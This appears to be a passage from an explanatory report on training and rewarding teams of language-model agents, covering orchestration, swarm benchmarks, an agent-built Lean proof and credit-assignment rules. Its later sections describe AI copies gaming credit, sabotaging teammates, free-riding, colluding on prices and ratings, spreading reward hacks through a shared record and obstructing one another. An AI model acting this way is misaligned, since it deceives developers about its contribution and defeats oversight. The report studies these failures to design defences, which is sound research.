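An even split takes 1 + 10 = 11 critical steps, while the lopsided one takes 1 + 28 = 29, barely fewer than working alone. A limit on critical steps therefore encourages balanced subtasks. It also gives the orchestrator no reason to launch subagents unless they shorten the longest branch.

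The number of critical steps does not reveal duplicated work. In the last row of the table, three subagents that repeat the same ten steps also take 11 critical steps, although they leave two thirds of the task undone. Once the other two terms are gone, only the task result can discourage this duplication.

The strength of this effect depends on the limit. With a limit of 15 critical steps, the team with duplicates has only 4 left after its first round, so it can't finish the other twenty steps and its result suffers. With a limit of 40, the orchestrator could run three rounds, each with three subagents repeating the same ten steps. That would complete the task in 33 critical steps and earn the same result as the clean split, but it would take 93 steps of work instead of 31.

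Counting critical steps can even encourage repetition. Suppose each of the three subagents fails 20% of the time, and the task needs all three parts. With one subagent per part, the run succeeds 51% of the time. With two per part, it would succeed 88% of the time if they failed independently, and it would still take 11 critical steps. Sometimes the second attempt is worth having, as in the earlier example with hypotheses A and B. But second attempts add nothing to the critical step count here, even though the developer pays for twice as much subagent work.

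A penalty on the total work of all subagents would close this gap in the reward. Moonshot's general training recipe already includes a reward for using fewer tokens. A designer could extend that to the whole team, keeping the penalty small enough that useful parallel work still increases the overall reward.

### What Kimi's swarm achieved

Moonshot calls the trained orchestrator and its subagents an agent swarm. According to its announcement, a swarm can use up to 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls per task. Moonshot compared the swarm with a single session of the same model on three tests. BrowseComp consists of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. WideSearch requires collecting large numbers of facts, and its score combines the share of reported items that are right with the share of right items that the model found. The third test, Moonshot's own, consists of very large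 tasks, such as reading more than 100 documents or writing over 100,000 words.

| Test | Single session | Agent swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's own test | 41.6% | 58.3% |

The single session that scored 60.6% on BrowseComp had no way to manage its context. When it could discard its accumulated history and continue, it scored 74.9%. That removes about four fifths of the swarm's lead (14.3 of 17.8 points) without any division of work. This agrees with the model in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, where clearing one session's context improves accuracy as much as giving each branch to a separate copy. The remaining 3.5 points could come from better splitting or from extra computation.

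The WideSearch comparison has a similar weakness. The single session again had no context management, and Moonshot counted a task as failed if it exceeded the context window.

The gain in speed is clearer. On WideSearch, a single session needed 3 to 4.5 times as many critical steps as the swarm to reach the same score. The Kimi Team reports the same range for execution time. The swarm's advantage grew as the target score rose from 30% to 70%. The single session's time went from about 1.8 to more than 7 units, while the swarm's stayed between 0.6 and 1.6. A wide search has many independent parts, so parallel work should save the most time on this kind of task.

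These savings are in time, not computing power. In the BrowseComp test, the orchestrator could take up to 15 steps and each subagent up to 100, so one round with ten subagents could involve 1,000 subagent steps but count as only 101 critical steps. Critical steps also don't measure duplication, so we can't tell from the reduction how often Kimi's subagents repeated one another's searches.

### Teams and single agents with the same budget

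Willison (2025), a software developer, had long doubted that running several prompts in parallel was worth the trouble when one well-written prompt would usually do. Anthropic's account of Claude Research changed his mind. But the team of agents that outperformed a single agent by 90.2% also used 3.75 times as many tokens, so the account doesn't show which would do better on the same token budget.

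Suppose the single agent answers 40% of questions correctly, which would put the team at 76%. Three separate attempts by the single agent would use fewer tokens than the team. If the attempts failed independently, and a selector always picked a correct answer when there was one, they would succeed 78% of the time. Real attempts tend to fail together, and picking the best one is hard, so repetition would probably do worse than 78%. But the published figures don't rule out that repetition explains most of the gain. Anthropic says such systems work mainly because they make it easier to use enough tokens on the problem.

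Anthropic's board-member example is better evidence for division, because the single agent failed while doing its searches one at a time. More such attempts would probably have failed the same way. The task is a long list of separate lookups, so each subagent has plenty to do without needing to know much about what the others found.

McFadyen and colleagues held the total number of tokens fixed, but every run in their comparison attempted the whole task. To isolate the value of an orchestrator, a developer would have to compare three uses of the same token budget: one session that can clear its context, several sessions that each attempt the whole task, and a team that divides it.

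Whether a task is worth giving to a team also depends on how many tokens the team uses. Claude Research uses about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. ByteByteGo reports that it works best on questions that can be split into parts and worked on in parallel, and less well on work whose parts depend closely on each other, such as coding. Epoch AI thinks that most economically valuable tasks can be divided into parts that need little shared context, but calls the exact proportion an open question.

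### A thousand agents and Fermat's Last Theorem

By late 2026, teams of agents were handling work whose parts depended heavily on one another. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, written in the programming language Lean. Andrew Wiles had published the first correct proof in 1995. Dozens of Claude agents worked on the Lean version for 11 days, used about six billion output tokens and proved some 29,500 intermediate theorems.

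The first attempts failed. The agents made early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. They also duplicated work, according to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University laboratory behind the software that solved the problem. About 7% of the final proof, excluding generated boilerplate, came from these attempts.

The software, Prove2Me, kept one shared graph that linked each statement to the smaller statements that would prove it. Any agent could split a statement, and any other agent could ask which unproved pieces were ready to work on. Each statement also had a description in ordinary language, so an agent could search for an existing result before trying to prove it. Statements and proofs were in separate files, which let many agents work without editing the same file.

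A split can also fail because one of the subtasks is impossible. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that agents usually checked whether a statement was true before another agent tried to prove it, which caught several false statements early. An orchestrator could likewise have a subagent check each brief before assigning it. This takes a little extra work, but a bad brief can waste a subagent's whole run.

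#### One lead and 999 helpers

In November 2026, Anthropic repeated the proof with a more conventional orchestrator. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a team of 1,000 agents running an early version of Fable 5.2, with no Prove2Me and no researcher directing the work. The prompt made one agent the lead, responsible for splitting the problem and assigning the parts. The other 999 were told to expect work from the lead and to ask if a task was unclear.

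The agents also had a shared database, where they claimed tasks, kept notes and recorded finished work. A database can process many simultaneous writes in an orderly way, so 1,000 agents can use one to claim tasks, as Carlini's 16 agents did with a folder of claim files. Finished proofs went to a shared code repository, where a grader checked them. Each agent had its own virtual machine, because a single shared machine had run short of memory, disk space or processing power in more than half of the runs with 100 agents.

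| | September | November |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Who split the work | Any agent, through the graph | The lead |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Length of proof | 13 million lines | About a seventh of that |

The second team was about nine times as fast and used a third of the tokens. Less duplicated proving may be part of the reason, but the two runs differed in too many ways to tell. The second team had a newer model. It also started with 47 proved lemmas from the first run, the necessary definitions, and a list of 60 statements to prove (the final theorem and 59 milestones). The milestones divided the problem into large pieces, so the lead didn't have to find the whole split itself.

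The extra agents also seem to have been far from fully used. The second team had at least ten times as many agents as the first but produced only about three times as many tokens per hour. Some agents may have been waiting for Lean to check a proof, and others for a task. A lead with 999 helpers can easily become the bottleneck, which is one reason to let helpers claim tasks themselves.

Formal proof suits large teams unusually well. Once an agent has stated a lemma correctly, others can use it without knowing how anyone will prove it, and the proof checker rejects any invalid proof. When Anthropic's teams built a game, they had no similar way to check whether the parts made a good game together, and putting one copy in charge made little difference.

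### Taking bids for the work

When it is unclear which subagent is best suited to a task, an orchestrator can ask for bids. In the contract net protocol, which the computer scientist Reid Smith published in 1980, a manager announces a task, the available workers submit bids, and the manager gives the task to the best bidder. For copies of a language model, each bid could be an estimate of how many steps the copy would need.

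Bidding doesn't help an orchestrator choose between copies that have just started from the same context. They would all submit about the same bid, and the orchestrator would have to break the tie by label or at random, which it could have done without bids. Bids become useful once the copies have different histories. Suppose copy 1 has read the code for a program's parser, copy 2 has read the code for its display, and there is one bug in each part. Each copy could fix the bug in the part it has read in 10 steps and the other bug in 30. Without bids, the orchestrator might assign each copy the bug in the part it hasn't read, which would take 60 steps in all. With bids, it would choose the assignment that takes 20.

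Selling one task at a time can still give a poor division, as this example shows.

| Steps needed | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | 10 | 12 |
| Copy 2 | 11 | 40 |

If the orchestrator offers A first, copy 1 wins it with a bid of 10. That leaves copy 2 to do B, for a total of 50 steps. Giving B to copy 1 and A to copy 2 would take only 23 steps. The orchestrator can find this division by collecting bids on both tasks before it assigns either.

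Bids also depend on how well the copies can predict their own work, and the Fermat project gives reason to doubt that they can do this reliably. On the morning of the fifth day, the agents estimated in their shared plan that the rest of one major theorem would take one to three weeks. They finished it that evening. Anthropic also describes a lemma that one agent expected to take days, until another noticed that its proof relied on a result the project had estimated would take months. The team proved that result, in the form it needed, within the 11-day run.

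If every copy's bid is wrong by the same factor, the ranking of bids doesn't change and the right copy still wins. Errors do harm when they differ between copies. For example, if one copy notices a difficulty that another overlooks, the copy that overlooked it makes the lowest bid and gets the task.

If the reward depends on winning tasks, a copy can also gain by bidding too low. In theory, a second-price auction removes this incentive by giving the task to the lowest bidder, which then receives the second-lowest bid in reward points. Suppose a task would take copy 1 ten steps and copy 2 thirty. If both bid honestly, copy 1 wins and receives 30 points for 10 steps of work. If copy 2 instead bids 5, it wins but receives 10 points for 30 steps. The auction works only if each copy's total reward falls with the steps it actually takes, and if training or the prompt makes the copy respond to that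 reward.

Asking every copy to bid also takes computing power. If 999 helpers each read a 500-token announcement, they process about half a million tokens before any of them starts the task. For short tasks, letting the first free helper claim the work uses less computing power, even if another would have been slightly faster. Bidding makes more sense for long tasks that draw on what particular copies have already learned, and the orchestrator can reduce the computation by asking only a few likely candidates.

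## Gaming the credit and colluding over it

A reward rule can fail when a copy finds an easier way to earn the reward than doing its part. A model can earn a novelty bonus by padding its answers with random text, a bonus for parallel work by launching subagents on trivial tasks, and a router's reward by sounding confident. Credit for contributions has further weaknesses, because each copy's credit depends on what the others submit. All of these behaviors can arise without planning, because training makes a behavior more likely whenever it raised the score. A capable model could also work out the trick by reading the rule in its prompt.

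### Submitting one finding twice

Suppose copies 1 and 2 have made the same finding, worth 1. The Shapley value gives each of them 1/2. If copy 1 submits the finding under two identities, each of the three identical submissions earns 1/3, so copy 1 collects 2/3 although the team has gained nothing. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) uses this example to explain a problem in markets where sellers supply data to improve a buyer's predictions. Data is easy to duplicate, and so are a language model's reports.

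A copy can gain credit by submitting the same work under several identities. The Shapley value credits whichever submission comes first in a random order, so a copy with nine of ten identical submissions gets 90% of the value. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) prove in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* that a player's total Shapley value never falls as it adds identities, provided returns diminish. The total approaches what the player's work would be worth alone. A copy whose finding overlaps with nobody else's already receives that amount, so it gains nothing by replicating. A copy can gain credit this way when its work overlaps with others', as it often does among copies of one model.

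*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) demonstrates the effect with two parties who train a program to recognize digits. One has examples of 0 and 8, and the other has examples of 2 and 8. As the second party replicates its data up to four times, its combined Shapley value rises and the honest party's falls.

Several other rules remove the gain. The Banzhaf value averages a copy's marginal contribution over every possible group of the others, giving each group equal weight. *A Marketplace for Data* keeps the Shapley value but multiplies it by $e^{-s}$, where $s$ is the sum of the submission's similarities to all other submissions, and an identical submission has similarity 1. The table shows what copies 1 and 2 receive when copy 1 uses more identities.

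| Copy 1's identities | Shapley value | Banzhaf value | Shapley with similarity penalty | Marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0 and 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 and 0.33 | 0.50 and 0.25 | 0.09 and 0.05 | 0 and 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.38 and 0.13 | 0.04 and 0.01 | 0 and 0 |

These rules distribute less than the full value of the work. With the similarity penalty, the two copies together receive only 0.37 even when both are honest. *A Marketplace for Data* proves that no rule can both distribute the full value and resist replication if the sellers are anonymous. Three identical anonymous submissions must receive equal amounts, which is 1/3 each if the rule distributes everything, so a seller who owns two of them gets 2/3 instead of the original 1/2.

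That is a drawback for a data market, but not for a developer who trains a model and has no budget to balance. Falconer, Kazempour and Pinson (2023) also object in *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets* that the similarity penalty reduces the pay of honest sellers whose data happens to be similar. This may be an advantage for a team whose members should do different work.

A copy might try to escape the penalty by rewording its second submission. Han and colleagues show that rewording gains little under a replication-robust rule that measures what each submission adds. If a reworded replica adds at most $\varepsilon$ to a team that already has the original, $k$ extra identities bring at most $(k+1)\varepsilon$ more than exact replicas would. A penalty based on similar wording doesn't limit the gain this way, because it can fail to detect the replica.

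Falconer and colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which replication changes nobody's reward. The rule credits each input to a prediction model only for its direct effect on the output. When a seller adds noisy replicas of its data, the model learns to give them zero weight, so they earn nothing and the other rewards stay the same. The proof covers linear regression, where every input has its own weight. Merging ten written reports involves no such weights, so the rule doesn't carry over directly to a team of language model copies.

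Such a team has a simpler remedy, because the software that starts the sessions can identify each one and give credit to sessions instead of submissions. A second submission from the same session then earns nothing. The software also has to count a subagent's submissions toward the copy that launched it, or a copy could replicate itself by launching subagents. Fixed identities don't prevent copy 1 from passing its finding to copy 3, which submits it as its own, and together those two would get 2/3.

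### Destroying a teammate's credit

When credit is based on marginal contribution, a copy gains no credit from replication, but it can wipe out another copy's credit. Suppose copy 1 has a finding worth 0.4 and copy 2 has one worth 1. If copy 1 also submits copy 2's finding, the team would have that finding without copy 2, so copy 2's credit falls from 1 to 0. Copy 1 still gets 0.4, but it now ranks first, which helps it if the designer gives more computing time to the copy with the most credit.

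Some training methods rank copies against each other without the developer intending it. GRPO subtracts a group's average reward from each member's reward, and it has this effect if the developer treats the team as the group. Copy 1's training signal is then −0.3 if it leaves copy 2's finding alone and +0.2 if it submits the finding too, while copy 2's signal falls from +0.3 to −0.2. Training would therefore encourage copy 1 to spoil copy 2's finding by duplicating it, and discourage copy 2 from making the finding. Subtracting an average normally doesn't change what a copy learns, but here copy 1's choice changes the average. The developer can avoid this by comparing copy 1's reward with the rewards copy 1 gets in other attempts at the same task.

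Falconer and colleagues call agents "spiteful" if they accept a loss to reduce others' pay, and point out that the similarity penalty doesn't stop such agents. The Banzhaf value doesn't stop them either. In the table, a second identity leaves copy 1's pay at 0.50 but halves copy 2's.

Under the Shapley value, a copy can gain by sabotaging another copy whose work overlaps with its own. If copies 1 and 2 have the same finding and copy 1 deletes copy 2's version, the total that the copies divide stays at 1 and copy 1's share rises from 1/2 to 1. Yang and colleagues argue that sabotage doesn't benefit the saboteur because it shrinks this total, but deleting duplicated work doesn't shrink it. The system should therefore store each submission where other copies can't change it.

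A designer can also reward only the copy that submits a finding first, according to the system's clock. Submitting the finding again then earns nothing and doesn't reduce the first copy's reward. However, this rule encourages copies to submit unfinished work and to keep their progress secret until they submit it.

### Keeping progress secret

Suppose two copies are trying to prove the same theorem, which is worth 1, and each has an independent 50% chance of success. Copy 1 has an intermediate result that would raise copy 2's chance to 90%. Sharing it would raise the team's chance of success from 75% to 95%. The table shows copy 1's expected reward for each choice.

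| Reward rule | Copy 1 keeps the result | Copy 1 shares it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Equal shares among copies that succeed | 0.375 | 0.275 |
| Marginal contribution, removing only copy 1's final answer | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Marginal contribution, removing its final answer and its messages | 0.25 | 0.45 |

Equal shares and the first kind of marginal contribution both reward secrecy, because copy 1 gets less credit when a teammate succeeds. The second kind also removes the help that copy 2 received, so sharing raises copy 1's reward by 0.20, the same amount by which it raises the team's chance of success.

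SHARP's reruns keep the teammates' finished work, so they can undervalue a copy that helped them. The replay that Yang and colleagues propose would count that help, but it would take much more computing power because every teammate has to redo its later work.

Copies can fail to share what they know even when they have no reason to keep it secret. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favored the wrong option, while facts that only one agent knew favored the right one. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. So rewarding copies for sharing may not be enough if the model doesn't recognize which of its facts matter to the others.

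### Letting others do the work

If copies divide the team's reward, each has less incentive to work. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026) describes a member of a six-person team who considers working five extra hours. That member would do all the extra work but receive a sixth of the benefit. Suppose a copy in a team of six is penalized 0.1 for extra work that adds 0.3 to the team's result. If it receives a sixth of the result, it earns 0.05 for the work, so it does better by idling. If each copy receives the full result, as under a shared reward, a copy earns 0.3 for the work, which is more than the penalty.

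Even then, a copy can idle if it expects a teammate to do enough. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) analyzes a game in which two players share a reward but each is penalized for its own effort. It has one equilibrium in which both players contribute equally and two in which one free-rides on the other. In experiments, ordinary agents learned to free-ride and then did badly with new partners. Agents trained to be wary of changes in their partner's behavior put in more effort and worked better with new partners. Free-riding is even riskier for two copies with the same context, because if one leaves the work to the other, the other does the same.

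A penalty on tokens or steps discourages a language model from working, but the model can also learn to idle without one. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied ReMA, which trains one set of weights to play two roles on mathematics problems. The roles take turns, one planning and the other carrying out the reasoning, and both receive the team's reward. After training, the reasoning role often wrote nothing, or only summarized what the planner had written.

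To measure this, Zhang and colleagues hid one role's turn from the model and checked how much the model's predictions for the next turn changed. Before training, both roles had a substantial effect. During ReMA training, the reasoning role's effect dropped almost to zero, and accuracy on MATH500 fell from 75.0% to 74.4%. A prompt discouraging trivial replies raised accuracy to 75.6%, but the reasoning role still had less effect than before training.

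Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the training algorithm, which divides the signal for each attempt by its number of turns. If a two-turn attempt and a six-turn attempt both succeed, each turn of the short one gets three times the reinforcement. Attempts with an idle role tended to be short, so training favored them. By the same formula, a short attempt that fails should be penalized more per turn than a long one, although Zhang and colleagues state the opposite. The bias toward idling would then come from the successful attempts.

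The paper's method, Dr. MAMR, removes the division and gives each turn extra credit for its influence on the next one. It also lets the reasoning role discard its earlier work and start again. The table shows average accuracy on seven sets of math problems.

| Model | Single agent, trained with GRPO | ReMA | Dr. MAMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1% | 52.0% | 58.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58.1% | 57.2% | 62.5% |

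With an idle member, the two-role team did worse than a single agent. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the smaller model scored 52.3% with the full method, 47.9% with the division left in and 45.3% without the influence credit, so fixing the formula alone wasn't enough. But a turn that sends a teammate in the wrong direction also has a large influence, so a copy might learn to write startling messages rather than useful ones. Zhang and colleagues combine this credit with the reward for a correct answer, which should limit the problem.

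Mentioning teammates can have a similar effect without any training. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) tested models with prompts that described other agents, without running those agents. Describing about two others was enough to make a model go along with the group instead of relying on its own reasoning. Accuracy fell more steeply with groups from a single model family than with mixed groups. Telling copies about their teammates helps them avoid collisions, but it may also make them rely on those teammates too much.

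### Vouching for one another

Copies can also inflate their credit together. Suppose two copies review each other's findings, which are worth 0.2 each but could pass for 1. If each approves the other's inflated claim, both get 1 instead of 0.2. A reviewer loses nothing by approving a false claim unless the designer ranks the copies. Ranking gives the reviewer a reason to expose the claim, which discourages this kind of collusion, but it also encourages copies to undermine one another's credit.

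The similarity that helps copies follow a common rule for splitting work may also help them exchange favors without discussing it, perhaps even more effectively. In DivvyBench, copies predicted their partner's choice far better when they had to choose the same target than when they had to choose different ones, and vouching for each other also requires both copies to do the same thing. But choosing targets involves no deception, so this is only weak evidence.

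Training can lead copies to vouch for one another without agreeing to do so. If the shared reward includes the copies' ratings of one another, generous ratings raise the reward, so training makes them more likely. If each copy's reward instead depends only on the ratings it receives, a copy benefits from rating a teammate generously only when a teammate rates it generously in return during the same run.

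#### The pricing experiment

Anthropic tested collusion in a pricing game. Three to eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale cost, and each tried to maximize its own profit. In the standard theory of a single round, sellers of identical goods undercut one another until the price falls to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on explicit minimum prices by round 3. Without a direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

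Individual rewards therefore don't guarantee that copies will compete. Removing private messages isn't enough to prevent collusion if copies can watch one another's choices, and a team's shared record of claims and results would let them do that.

In other respects, a market is a poor model of a team. A seller gets a high price as soon as a buyer pays it, whereas a copy that claims credit still has to convince whoever assigns it. Sellers who meet repeatedly can also punish anyone who undercuts them, which copies that work together only once can't do. Human sellers collude too, and Anthropic doesn't report a comparison with a mixed group of models, so we can't tell how much the agents' similarity contributed to the collusion.

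Similarity can also hinder cooperation. Anthropic had agents play repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. The agents could communicate, yet they all settled on the same strategy and defected simultaneously, which sharply reduced their rewards.

#### Cheating that spreads through the record

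Copies can cheat together without agreeing to. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating in a way the instructions forbade. In experiments with GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of submissions, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted then cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

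Rejecting the cheat reduced copying but didn't stop it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw one in the record cheated too. They may have learned from the record how to pass the test, regardless of how the attempt was labeled. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

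A shared record can show copies which tasks are open, taken or finished without showing them failed submissions. Warnings from honest teammates also reduced cheating. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings helped much less once the record showed the cheat as accepted, and 82% of agents then cheated despite a warning. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, so the rates may not apply to other work.

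### Copies with conflicting instructions

Having the same weights doesn't give copies the same goal. Anthropic asked three copies of one model to port the same program, each to a different programming language. At first, the copies didn't know about one another. In every model tested, they soon assumed the others were impeding them on purpose and began to obstruct one another's work while protecting their own.

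Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model and recorded how each conflict ended. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce that all three copies accepted. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most conflicts either ended with one copy shutting the others out or didn't end. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually settled within two hours. The Mythos models often shut the others out first and agreed to a truce later, so greater capability didn't simply make copies more peaceful.

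These copies were following incompatible instructions, not competing for credit. But a reward for finishing first among teammates also gives copies incompatible goals, since only one can win it. The experiment suggests that a designer shouldn't count on shared weights to keep copies cooperating in such a contest.

Several groups of Mythos 5 copies settled which programming language to use with a performance contest, and the losers gave up their assigned languages. In one case, the copy assigned Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but probably favor Rust. Copies that help choose how to measure their contributions could do the same, so the designer should set the measure before work starts.

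### Taking the scoring away from the copies

An arbiter outside the team can award the credit to prevent copies from vouching for one another. In Anthropic's search for software vulnerabilities, for example, a separate agent judged the findings. The arbiter's reward need not depend on how much work it approves.

An arbiter that runs the same model can still share the copies' blind spots. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) warns that during training, a verifier from the same model family can drift together with the model until its scores become uninformative. A developer can freeze the arbiter, use a different model or, where the task allows, use a program such as a proof checker.

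Calculating credit from reruns instead of the copies' own claims makes exaggeration useless, because only a copy's effect on the result counts. But a rerun uses the same scorer as the original run. In Vaid's experiments, removing a copy that had cheated successfully would make the program fail the faulty test, so that copy would get full credit.

A copy can also earn credit by making itself hard to replace. Suppose it stores the team's only usable notes in a form that no other copy understands. Deleting its output at the end would ruin the team's result, so the copy would appear to have contributed everything. Replaying the run from the start without that copy gives the others a chance to keep their own notes, so the credit comes closer to what the copy added.

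Because replays take a lot of compute, a designer may check only some claims, which calls for heavy penalties. Suppose an honest claim earns 0.2, an inflated one earns 1, and the designer checks one claim in ten. Inflating a claim has a lower expected score than honesty only if a caught copy scores below −7, since 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−7) = 0.2. Such a penalty is easy to impose in training, but rare large penalties make the updates noisy and punish honest copies severely when the check is wrong. If the designer checks half the claims, a score below −0.6 is enough.

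Removing rankings takes away the main reason to spoil a teammate's credit, but a designer with limited computing power still has to decide which lines of work to continue. The designer can rank those instead of the copies. If copy 2 finds promising evidence for hypothesis A, the system gives hypothesis A more computing time, which any free copy can use. Copy 1 then gains no computing time by submitting the same evidence, and copy 2 can share it without losing any.
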